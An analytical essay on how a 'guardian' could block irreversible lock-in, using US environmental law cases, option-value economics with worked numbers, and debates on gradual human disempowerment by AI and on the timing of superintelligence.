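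In *North Slope Borough v. Andrus* (1980), the D.C. Circuit let the government sell oil leases in the Beaufort Sea, off northern Alaska, despite the risk to bowhead whales. The government kept control over exploration and drilling, so the sale left the alternatives open. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Houston* (1998), the Ninth Circuit ruled against the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams and canals, for renewing long-term water contracts with California irrigation districts before consultation was complete. The bureau had promised away water that an alternative might have needed for fish, even though signing the contracts destroyed nothing.

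The Act also backs section 7(d) with a penalty that a guardian could use. An agency or company that wants an ordinary exemption from the Act has to show that it made no forbidden commitments during consultation. Anyone who starts building early, in the hope that a half-finished project will be hard to refuse, loses the right to ask for that exemption.

Section 7(d) is hard to apply to a long reflection because it protects alternatives that someone can describe. Under the wildlife services' regulations, an alternative must fit the project's purpose, lie within the agency's authority, be economically and technologically feasible, and avoid jeopardizing the species. Engineers can list the alternatives for a dam project in a few months. People who are still working out what is valuable don't have such a list, since finding the alternatives is much of the reflection's purpose. A ban on actions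 that rule out unknown alternatives could cover nearly any action.

### Losses that money can repair

A judge deciding whether to stop something before trial applies a different test. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

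Harm is irreparable, roughly, when a later award of money couldn't make up for it. This differs from irreversibility. If a builder demolishes the wrong warehouse, the original is gone, but the owner can use the money to build another. If a factory pollutes a family's only well for two years, the water may recover fully, but money may not make up for the time the family の spent without clean well water. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), the Supreme Court observed that money can seldom make up for environmental damage, which is often permanent or at least long-lasting.

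But the Court refused to stop the oil exploration off Alaska that the villagers opposed. It thought the exploration was unlikely to harm the animals they hunted and fished. It also considered that the companies had committed about $70 million to one summer's exploration and would have lost that money for good under an injunction. So a purely financial loss can also be irreparable if nobody will pay it back. A guardian's veto would often cause such losses, which is a reason to have a fund that compensates people whose projects it wrongly blocks, although the guardian itself can't raise taxes to pay for one.

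The word "likely" is a bigger problem. In *Winter*, which was about the Navy's use of sonar in waters with whales, the lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court said that this was too lenient. That seems sensible for ordinary lawsuits, since almost any project might do permanent damage. It would be disastrous for a guardian. An experiment with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million, but a judge who applied the test literally would let it proceed because the harm isn't likely. The guardian would need a probability threshold that falls as the possible loss grows.

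The question about money is still useful as a filter. If a payment or a replacement would make up for a loss, the guardian has no good reason to block the action.

### From the Tellico Dam to the Gulf

In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court enforced a nearly absolute block. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had nearly finished the Tellico Dam, after spending roughly $100 million, when biologists discovered a small fish called the snail darter in the river behind it. Closing the dam's gates would destroy the fish's only known habitat. The Court ruled six to three that work on the dam had to stop. It concluded that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost," so judges could not weigh the fish's survival against the dam's value.

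Congress responded within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the God Squad, which could exempt projects from the Act. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), its first decisions were to refuse an exemption for Tellico and to grant one, with conditions, for a dam in Wyoming that threatened whooping cranes. In 1979 Congress overrode the refusal by exempting Tellico in a spending bill, and the authority closed the dam's gates and flooded the river. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more elsewhere. In 1992 the committee exempted some timber sales in the habitat of the northern spotted owl, but that decision did not survive a court challenge.

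The ordinary route to an exemption is demanding. An applicant must first finish consultation in good faith. A cabinet secretary then holds a hearing and writes a report, and the Secretary of State can stop the process if the exemption would break a treaty. The committee has at least seven members: six senior federal officials and someone for each affected state. At least five members must vote in favor, in person. They must find that no reasonable alternative exists, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters regionally or nationally, and that nobody violated section 7(d). They must also set measures to reduce the damage.

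But section 7(j) of the Act contains a shortcut. The committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for reasons of national security. The Act doesn't define those reasons or specify what the finding must contain.

Nobody used the shortcut until 2026. On March 13, the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, told the Interior Secretary that national security required an exemption for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee met on March 31 and approved the exemption unanimously. The meeting took 15 minutes, according to *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Members generally said Hegseth's finding left them no discretion to refuse.

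The Gulf program would probably have failed the ordinary test, which allows an exemption only when there is no alternative. In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that the program was likely to jeopardize the Rice's whale, mainly because ships hit the animals, but it also identified an alternative based on collision-avoidance technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) cites an official estimate that 51 Rice's whales remain.

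Hegseth based his case for an exemption largely on the risk that lawsuits over the 2025 assessment might halt production, which he argued would harm military readiness and help adversaries such as Iran and Russia. In their complaint, which Earthjustice published, the environmental groups object that this treats relief a court might someday grant as a threat to national security. If Hegseth's argument is sound, it could apply to any block that judges are willing to enforce against an important industry, and more effective enforcement would strengthen the case for an exemption.

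The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. The assessment behind it assumes that a lease can last 40 years, so some of the activity could continue until about 2069. By the test in *Peterson*, the exemption itself looks like a partial point of commitment, because Congress can still repeal it, the Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies to the whales, and the committee's order keeps some protective measures already in the program. House Democrats have introduced a bill to restore the lost protections, according to the campaign page *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species* (Wyner, 2026).

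So far, the lawsuits have mostly been about which court should hear them. The Center for Biological Diversity tried to stop the meeting, but Judge Rudolph Contreras refused on March 27 because he doubted that he had jurisdiction, as Bloomberg Law reported in *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues*. After the vote, NRDC's *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026) challenged both Hegseth's finding and the exemption in a district court. The U.S. government's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) answered that only appeals courts can review the committee's exemptions.

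Farah (2026) reported in June, in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, that a judge had dismissed a separate challenge to the 2025 assessment as moot because of the exemption.

On November 23 Judge Contreras dismissed a suit by Healthy Gulf and four other groups, the third district-court dismissal in eight days, according to *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026). He ruled that the case belonged in the appeals courts and did not consider whether the exemption was lawful. Consolidated challenges are before the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Some of the groups had also filed in the D.C. Circuit and objected to how the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation combined the cases, but the panel rejected their objections in its *Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*. At the end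 of November, eight months after the vote, no court had ruled on whether the exemption was legal.

### What works without a state above the parties

The point-of-commitment test is the one most worth borrowing. For any project on its list, the guardian could insist that someone keep an unconditional power to stop the next stage. But the clause in the Palisades leases had force only because a court could rule against a company that drilled without permission and have its order enforced. Two rival powers that put the same clause in a treaty have no one to enforce it, so the power to refuse has to be partly physical. For example, one side could store the other's fuel, or a probe could carry a receiver that makes it obey a recall signal. A guardian should probably ignore any power to refuse that exists only on paper, unless someone can enforce it.

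Section 7(d) would work well as a rule for single applications. While the guardian examined a project, the applicant could do anything that left the known alternatives open. The guardian's review would need a deadline, because consultation eventually ends, whereas a review of a probe launch might last as long as the reflection. If the rule applied throughout the reflection, it would come close to the freeze that Hanson fears.

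The irreparable-harm test depends more than the others on a state, because a loss can be repaired only if someone can assess the damage and the person who caused it can pay and be made to do so. Without these conditions, a loss that a court could have repaired becomes irreparable. The test would therefore give the guardian the widest powers where it had the least backing, such as in disputes between great powers or far from Earth.

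All of these rules also exist because a legislature allows them to. Congress narrowed NEPA's wording in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025) reports that the House voted 221 to 196 in December 2025 for the SPEED Act, which would speed up environmental reviews. A guardian would either answer to a body like Congress, which could release any project the guardian had blocked, or answer to nobody, which raises the question of who has the last word.

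The wording of the exceptions matters too. In the Endangered Species Act, Congress wrote several pages of procedure for the ordinary route and one sentence for national security, and that sentence was enough for an exemption. In a guardian's mandate, an exception that rests on an undefined term and one official's judgment would help a powerful applicant more than winning every argument about irreversibility. It would be worse if that official belonged to the government that wanted the project. However, leaving out exceptions might not make the block last longer. The Supreme Court found none in the Act in 1978, but the gates of the Tellico Dam closed the next year.

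The exemption also took effect immediately (Holland & Knight, 2026), while the courts spent months deciding where to hear the challenges. Section 7(d) sets the opposite default by requiring a project to avoid irreversible steps until the review is over. A guardian's mandate should apply the same default to exceptions, so that a decision to lift a block has no effect until someone has had the chance to challenge it and get an answer.

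## Catching lock-in that builds up from reversible steps

Testing one project at a time will miss a change that no single project causes. Hanson objected that small choices add up to this kind of change, which people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. He argued that the choices are correlated across people and across time, and that people's expectations and desires shift along with their actions.

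The argument depends on how correlated the steps are. Suppose 1,000 towns each take one small step a year, either toward some outcome or away from it. If they decide by coin flips, the steps mostly cancel, and after ten years the net movement is typically around 100 steps out of 10,000. If 60% of the steps go the same way, the net movement is 2,000.

Hanson thought that stopping this drift would take a world government, because it needs far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics. He also expected people living under such a regime to get used to a static world of debate about values, and many of them to come to think it ideal. If ending the regime took a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. He did allow that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and any attempt by a guardian to deal with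 gradual lock-in will probably have to stay within those limits.

### Decisions that nobody made

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this process the "tyranny of small decisions." His example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway didn't earn enough to continue and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had chosen other ways to travel.

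Suppose, using invented numbers, that the railway lost $150,000 a year and 10,000 residents would each have paid $20 a year to have a train they could count on in a snowstorm. Their $200,000 would have covered the loss. But the railway sold only tickets, so residents had no way to pay to keep the train available.

William Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's idea to ecology. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland as people converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses. Nobody planned this, and Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if anyone had asked. The Florida Everglades declined in the same way, as people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami one at a time. Odum couldn't see how anyone would reverse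 the decline.

The marshes are a harder case for a guardian than the train. The train ended with one large decision by one company, which a guardian could at least have blocked, though it couldn't have paid for the trains. The loss of the marshes involved no such decision, since losing the last acre was much like losing the first.

Lock-in could build up from many individual choices. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations not inheriting their parents' values. If parents could one day choose their children's preferences, each choice would affect one child, but together the choices might lock in the moral views of the time.

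### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a cumulative lock-in that AI could cause without any system seizing power. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labor for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who might refuse an order. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens, and their citizens have less influence over them.

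If AI becomes a better substitute for human work and judgment, each company or ministry has an ordinary competitive reason to replace people. Each replacement reduces the institution's need for people, which had kept it responsive to them. People can still vote, strike and boycott, but with less effect. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, its citizens rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

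The main reply is that people would still own things. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that when wages disappear, income flows to the owners of capital, who are human by default, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. On this view, it is more likely for a few people to hold nearly all the power than for everyone to lose influence. The essay puts the chance that everyone loses influence despite developers having solved technical alignment at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

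In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to the sociology in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He says they include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would counteract it, so in their account society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects mobilization and conflict, which could change the course of events considerably.

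The reply about capital doesn't help a guardian much, because a world that belongs permanently to a few hundred shareholders is also locked in. The reply about time is more serious, since a guardian is unnecessary if people can notice the drift and reverse it themselves. But a strike works only while employers need workers. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, though it is unclear whether they would do it while they still had leverage.

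AI advisers might warn people that lock-in is building up. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter hopefully suggests that anyone unhappy with where things were heading could ask an AI what to do. The commenter then doubts this, because an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people won't supply the wisdom they lack. If someone prefers not to disturb the status quo, the AI may help them leave it alone.

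### A cap on the running total

A threshold for single steps can't catch lock-in that builds up gradually. Suppose each step raises the cost of reversal by 5%, and the guardian blocks only steps that raise it by more than 10%. The guardian never acts, and after 50 steps reversal costs 1.05^50, or about 11.5, times as much as at the start. Lowering the threshold to 4% doesn't solve the problem, because 64 steps of 3.9% reach the same point.

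Capping the total prevents this only if the count starts at the right point and never restarts. If the cap is double the starting cost, the first 14 steps bring the total to 1.98 times the starting cost, and the guardian blocks the fifteenth because it would bring the total to 2.08 times.

| Rule | First step blocked | Cost of reversal after 50 attempted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Block single steps above 10% | None | 11.5 times the start |
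| Cap at double, counted from the first step | Step 15 | 1.98 times |
| Cap at double, but the count begins ten steps late | Step 25 | 3.2 times |
| Cap at double, with a fresh count every ten steps | None | 11.5 times |

The outcome in the last row could easily happen by accident. A review every decade that measured change "since the last review" would look responsible but block nothing. Whoever sets the starting date therefore has as much influence as whoever sets the cap, and choosing that date raises the baseline problem again. Starting at the guardian's founding accepts all earlier change, while starting a century before that might put the total over the cap on the first day.

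The US Clean Air Act contains a working cap of this sort. In areas with clean air, it lets the level of certain pollutants rise by only a fixed amount above a baseline, which is the level when the first large plant applied for a permit there. States usually give out the allowed increase first come, first served, so a later factory may need a cleaner design or someone else's agreement to cut pollution. This is possible because instruments can measure the pollutants and a regulator already licenses every large plant. There is no comparable unit for how hard a social change is to undo. Steps can also interact. Two 5% steps should compound to 10.25%, but if one weakens unions and the other weakens courts, the true figure could be much higher.

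Someone also has to decide who is held responsible for the total increase in the cost of reversal. The fifteenth actor can fairly complain that their step raises that cost by 5%, the same as everyone else's. If reversal cost $100 million at the start, the first step added $5 million and the fifteenth would add $9.9 million. But the fifteenth adds more only because of the 14 steps before it, so this is a weak reason to make that actor bear the whole burden. A first come, first served rule also gives people a reason to take their steps early once they know that a cap is coming, so the guardian may speed up the change it was meant to slow.

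It would be fairer to let the fifteenth actor go ahead if it gets someone to reverse an earlier step. The applicants would do the bargaining, and the guardian would still only refuse or not refuse. The early actors would get something valuable for free, which is unattractive, but less so than a guardian that gets rich by auctioning allowances.

None of this works for steps that people take without applying for permission, such as hiring an AI bookkeeper or no longer taking the train. Capping choices like these would require licensing each one, or banning everyone from making them once the total reached the limit.

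### How environmental review handled accumulation

Congress had gradual damage in mind when it passed the National Environmental Policy Act. A Senate report on the bill complained that the country was still making important environmental decisions in "small but steady increments." But an agency could avoid writing an impact statement by splitting a large project into pieces too small to need one. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations forbidding this. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Ninth Circuit applied the principle to the Forest Service, which had studied a logging road in Idaho separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve.

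A guardian could easily copy the ban on splitting. If a company splits a probe factory across 20 permits, the guardian can treat them as one project. But the ban doesn't help when 20 unconnected companies each want one permit.

On paper, the same regulations also required agencies to consider cumulative effects, not only direct and indirect ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Reviews and the 118th Congress*. An agency had to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them.

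Courts could also require a review of a whole program. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the commission was willing to write environmental impact statements for individual breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The D.C. Circuit required a statement for the entire development program, even though serious effects might be more than a decade away. It reasoned that research spending determines which technologies will be available in 10, 20 or 30 years, and that once the money is spent, the balance of costs and benefits shifts toward using the technology it funded. Program-wide review partly fills a gap in the point-of-commitment test, which ignores how hard it becomes to refuse a project after someone has spent billions on it.

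In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining on the northern Great Plains, the Supreme Court held that the government had to write a region-wide environmental impact statement only if it had proposed a region-wide plan. Under that rule, program review can miss losses like that of Connecticut's marshes, which disappeared without anyone proposing a plan.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court narrowed what agencies have to study. It held that the board approving an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin didn't have to consider upstream and downstream projects, such as new drilling and refining, that were separate in time or place. The vote was 8 to 0, with Justice Gorsuch not taking part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The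 Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, add that agencies can also leave out projects beyond their control. The case was about the knock-on effects of one project, not the sum of many, but it still matters for cumulative totals because other people's projects make up most of them.

The Council also removed its regulations in an interim rule in February 2025 and confirmed the removal in January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The Council notes in its guidance that the Act never uses the term "cumulative effects." Agencies now follow their own procedures. The Interior Department dropped the requirement to analyze cumulative impacts in its final rule of February 2026, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. The Act still covers the "reasonably foreseeable environmental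 effects of the proposed agency action," as quoted in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments* (2025), but an agency can read that as the effects of its own action alone.

Congress has considered going further than *Seven County*, which excused agencies from considering effects related to separate existing or future projects. A version of the SPEED Act published by Bill Sponsor would forbid agencies to consider those effects. On December 1, 2026, the House sent President Trump a different bill, H.R. 2347, which would set one-year and two-year deadlines for environmental reviews, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026).

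The narrowing rests on a sensible idea, that a board with power over railways shouldn't have to answer for oil wells it can't regulate. A guardian would have the same excuse. The fewer things it can block, the less of any cumulative effect it controls, and the easier it is to justify not examining the rest.

### Warnings, drills and reports

The other remedies, such as a warning threshold, need less power than a cap. With 5% steps, an alarm set at one and a half times the starting cost would go off at step 9, six steps before a cap set at double the starting cost would take effect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. But they list the tipping points as an open research question, so for now any alarm level would be a guess. Publishing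 the level would also change how people behaved. Jedlička compares forecasts about AI to a rumor that a bank is failing, which can ruin a sound bank. An alarm could likewise start a rush or a protest movement.

Periodic proof that people can still take back control seems more promising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. People can test the second condition. A ministry that had automated its benefits office could hand a random 5% of cases back to human officials for a month each year, and publish how long the work took and what it cost. Repeating the exercise would provide real data for the running total.

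These drills can mislead when changes are correlated. Ten ministries might each pass by borrowing the same 200 retired officials, even though all ten could never switch back together. So some drills have to be joint, which makes them expensive. The guardian can't order anyone to restore what a failed drill shows they have lost; it can only refuse the next step. The pass mark therefore has to be strict enough that people fail while recovery is still practical.

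The mildest remedy is a duty to report without a veto, which is roughly what environmental review has always been. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court called such review a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*). An office could measure slow changes and publish the totals without controlling anybody, but everyone could ignore its reports. Odum noticed that the higher authorities who should have looked at the whole picture often left the decision to lower levels by default.

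Kahn's remedy suggests a way to make reports lead to a decision. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* explains his view that people escape the trap only if someone offers them the full range of alternatives as one large choice. So a report that a total had passed some level could require a legislature to vote on the total itself, such as whether to keep the marshes or whether humans should still decide criminal appeals. The legislature could vote for the change, but it would at least have made that decision deliberately.

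### How much drift a mandate should cover

A guardian with a veto over every contribution to a hard-to-reverse change would have a say over hiring, farming, schooling and having children. It would also have to choose starting dates, share out allowances and hear complaints from people who applied after the allowances ran out. That is most of what a general government does, so Hanson's description would be accurate. Once people needed permission for ordinary things, the guardian could also set terms for granting it.

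Letting the guardian ignore accumulation is just as hard to accept. MacAskill lists immortality among the ways that today's values could last indefinitely, because rulers have always died eventually. A ruler might become immortal through 40 ordinary drugs that each add a few years of life, and it is hard to say which one a guardian should have blocked. A guardian that can block only single irreversible acts could do its job perfectly while people lost the influence they would need to carry out whatever the reflection concluded.

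The veto should probably cover accumulation only where the total can be counted and the few large actors adding to it already need permission. Binding claims to other star systems would qualify, and so might the share of the world's launch capacity that one owner controls. For these, the mandate could set the cap and the starting date, so that the guardian chose neither. An office with no power to block anything would handle all more diffuse accumulation through drills, reports and compulsory votes.

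The veto would therefore not cover most of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by getting around it. Protection against this drift would depend on voters, unions and legislatures acting on what the reports showed them. They would have to act early because, according to Kulveit and colleagues, as governments come to need their citizens less, they listen to them less.

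## Deciding when delay is worth its cost

A guardian that recognizes an irreversible action must still decide whether blocking it would do any good. Every block has a downside, even if only lost time, and people may learn nothing while it lasts. Economists have had a theory of this choice since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on it. Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein retells it, is a redwood forest that people could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging.

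Cost-benefit analysts usually replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and recommend going ahead if the total is positive. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) concedes that this may seem irrational but says generations of analysts, himself included, have done it. This leaves out what people might learn in the meantime. If they keep a forest and learn that it is worth little, they can still cut it down, but if they cut it down first, anything they learn about its value comes too late to change the decision. Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" for the value of keeping that choice open.

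Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual, so irreversible actions are not always wrong.

Michael Hanemann later showed that quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who hasn't acted yet. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized a related idea from finance. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a call option, a right to buy an asset at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the factory's cost. Fisher argued that this option value and quasi-option value were the same, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they differ. The confusion persists in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, which says near the start that the two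 are distinct and at the end that economists came to recognize them as the same.

### Three ways to value waiting

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the two using a model with two periods. In the first period, someone either takes an irreversible action or waits. If they wait, they can choose again in the second period, once the truth is known.

What holding off is worth depends on how the person thinks about the second period. With learning, they expect to find out the truth and then act only if it is favorable. Without learning, they expect to be able to act later, but only on what they know today. The third possibility is that they treat the choice as now or never, so holding off means never acting at all. Traeger then defines:

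- quasi-option value = waiting with learning − waiting without learning
- simple option value = waiting without learning − never acting
- net present value = acting now − never acting

One should act now only if net present value exceeds quasi-option value plus simple option value. The value of never acting cancels out, so the rule only compares acting now with waiting and learning.

Suppose an action brings an immediate gain of 4 and, later, either a gain of 10 with probability 0.6 or a loss of 12 with probability 0.4. Someone who waits gives up the 4 but can still take the later gamble. Acting now is worth 4 + 6 − 4.8 = 5.2 on average and never acting is worth 0, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the action. But if waiting reveals how the gamble will turn out, the person will take it only when the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and is better than acting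 now. If waiting reveals nothing, the person will still take the gamble, but it is worth only 6 − 4.8 = 1.2, so acting now is better. Acting now is also better if the probability of the loss is 0.3, because it is then worth 7.4, while waiting is worth at most 7.

| | Bad outcome has probability 0.4 | Bad outcome has probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting now (net present value) | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Waiting with learning | 6 | 7 |
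| Waiting without learning | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Quasi-option value | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Simple option value | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Dixit-Pindyck value | 0.8 | 0 |
| Better choice | Wait | Act now |

The possible gain of 10 doesn't affect which choice is better, because someone who waits will also collect it if the news is good. Waiting gives up 4 for certain but avoids an expected loss of 12 times the probability of the bad outcome, so it is better whenever that probability is above one third. So an applicant who promises the guardian enormous benefits gives it no reason to hurry, unless waiting would reduce those benefits.

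By the same arithmetic, the probability of harm needed to justify waiting falls as the possible loss grows. If the possible loss is 1,200 instead of 12, waiting is better once the probability exceeds a third of 1%. The test for irreparable harm in *Winter* had no such sliding threshold and required harm to be "likely".

The Dixit-Pindyck value is the best someone can do if they can wait and learn, minus the best they can do if the choice is now or never. It is 6 − 5.2 = 0.8 in the first column and zero in the second, where acting now is best either way, but quasi-option value in the second column is still 3.6. Quasi-option value can never be negative in this model, since a sensible person can always ignore what they learn. A guardian that only had to show that waiting had some quasi-option value could therefore block almost anything. According to Fisher and Hanemann, the economist A. Myrick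 Freeman once confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting, and wrongly concluded that it could be negative. A guardian would be prone to the opposite mistake of treating any quasi-option value as proof that waiting was best.

A positive Dixit-Pindyck value is a better trigger for a block because it means waiting beats both acting now and never acting. But the guardian shouldn't treat a value of zero as permission to proceed, since a project that is bad whatever anyone learns also has a value of zero.

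### What people will learn, and by when

So far we have assumed that waiting always reveals the truth. If it does so only with probability *q*, and the bad outcome has a probability of 0.4, waiting is worth 1.2 + 4.8*q*. That exceeds 5.2 only if *q* is above about 0.83, so a good study with a 70% chance of settling the question would not justify the delay in this example.

A guardian that wants to delay an action should have to say what question is open, who is working on it, when they are likely to have an answer and how likely they are to get one. It should also have to say which answer would lead it to refuse. If it would make the same decision whatever the answer, waiting for the answer does not justify the delay.

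The same reasoning determines how long the block should last. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that the opportunity to act disappears. If the answer is certain to come after four years, waiting is worth 6 × 0.97⁴, or about 5.31, which is more than acting now is worth. If it takes five years, waiting is worth about 5.15, which is less, so the guardian should allow the action at the start. The worst course would be to block it for four years and then give up, since that runs most of the risk of waiting without getting the answer.

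If the wait ends without an answer, the immediate gain of 4 has already gone, so acting is now worth only 1.2, while waiting again is worth 1.2 + 4.8*q* before allowing for the 3% risk. Even with that risk, a chance of learning of about 1% in the next year is enough to justify another year's delay. A guardian that honestly recalculated at every deadline could therefore extend the block forever, which is the endless regime that Hanson fears. The problem arises because most of the loss from delay in the example comes at the beginning. If the applicant lost another 4 with each year of waiting, an extension would be no easier to justify than the original block. The guardian should probably have to set a final date when it first imposes a block, and not be able to extend it just because the applicant has already lost most of what they could lose.

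Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, show what an estimate might look like. Researchers had found a wild perennial relative of corn in Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to develop a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann combined a simplified model of the American corn market with invented figures, including a 25% chance that preserving the land would produce any benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value of preserving it for the time being was $0.328 billion, so development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than this amount.

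Including the option value could thus change the decision even when the average outcome strongly favored development, although the option value was only about a tenth of the expected future benefits of development. There is little empirical evidence on the size of these values. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a small survey about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount people would pay. A guardian would have much worse data than either study had, because there is no market price for settling a galaxy.

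### Things that people learn only by acting

The case for waiting is much weaker if nobody can learn without acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where someone has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to be worth extracting. In such cases, the prospect of learning is a reason to do some development early.

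In the worked example, if only acting reveals the truth, waiting is worth 1.2 and acting is worth 5.2. But a small trial may be better than either. Suppose one tenth of the project is enough to reveal the truth, and gains and losses are proportional to how much of the project is carried out. The trial is worth 0.52, and the chance to complete the other nine tenths if the news is good is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, for a total of 5.92. This is nearly as good as learning the truth by waiting.

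How much one has to do in order to learn is therefore crucial. Freeman assumed that even a little development would reveal everything, which Fisher and Hanemann thought was an extreme case. They thought that learning usually doesn't depend on development when the uncertainty is about what development would destroy. For example, biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting the forest down.

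A guardian could use this distinction to decide what to allow. Engineers may have to build and fly a probe to learn whether its recall system works, so it makes sense to let them test one that can't copy itself. People can mostly discuss, without launching anything, whether they should fill the galaxy with copies of themselves. Some moral learning does come from experience, such as living under new institutions, but those experiments are usually reversible, so the guardian shouldn't have power over them.

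The hardest cases are those where even the smallest informative trial could do as much damage as the full program. For example, a single self-replicating probe launched as a trial may eventually settle as much space as a thousand would. Even if an applicant is right that only a trial can answer the question, that may still be a bad reason to allow one.

### Delay can be irreversible too

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers how long people alive today should wait before building AI systems far more capable than humans, which might cure disease and aging but might also kill everyone. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon and risk dying in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and those who die during a delay won't benefit if the AI later succeeds.

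Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay depends on how fast the research progresses. A short wait is enough when progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little when it is very slow, so the best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow. In most of the cases he models, the best delay is under ten years, but if the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

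For many settings of the model in his paper, Bostrom favors moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A guardian following this approach would impose the delay just before the point of commitment. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, however, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances.

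The 97% figure depends on counting only people who are alive now. Bostrom notes that when we also count everyone who might live in the future, very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk. So the right length for a block can depend on how much future people matter, which is one of the questions people are supposed to answer during the period of reflection.

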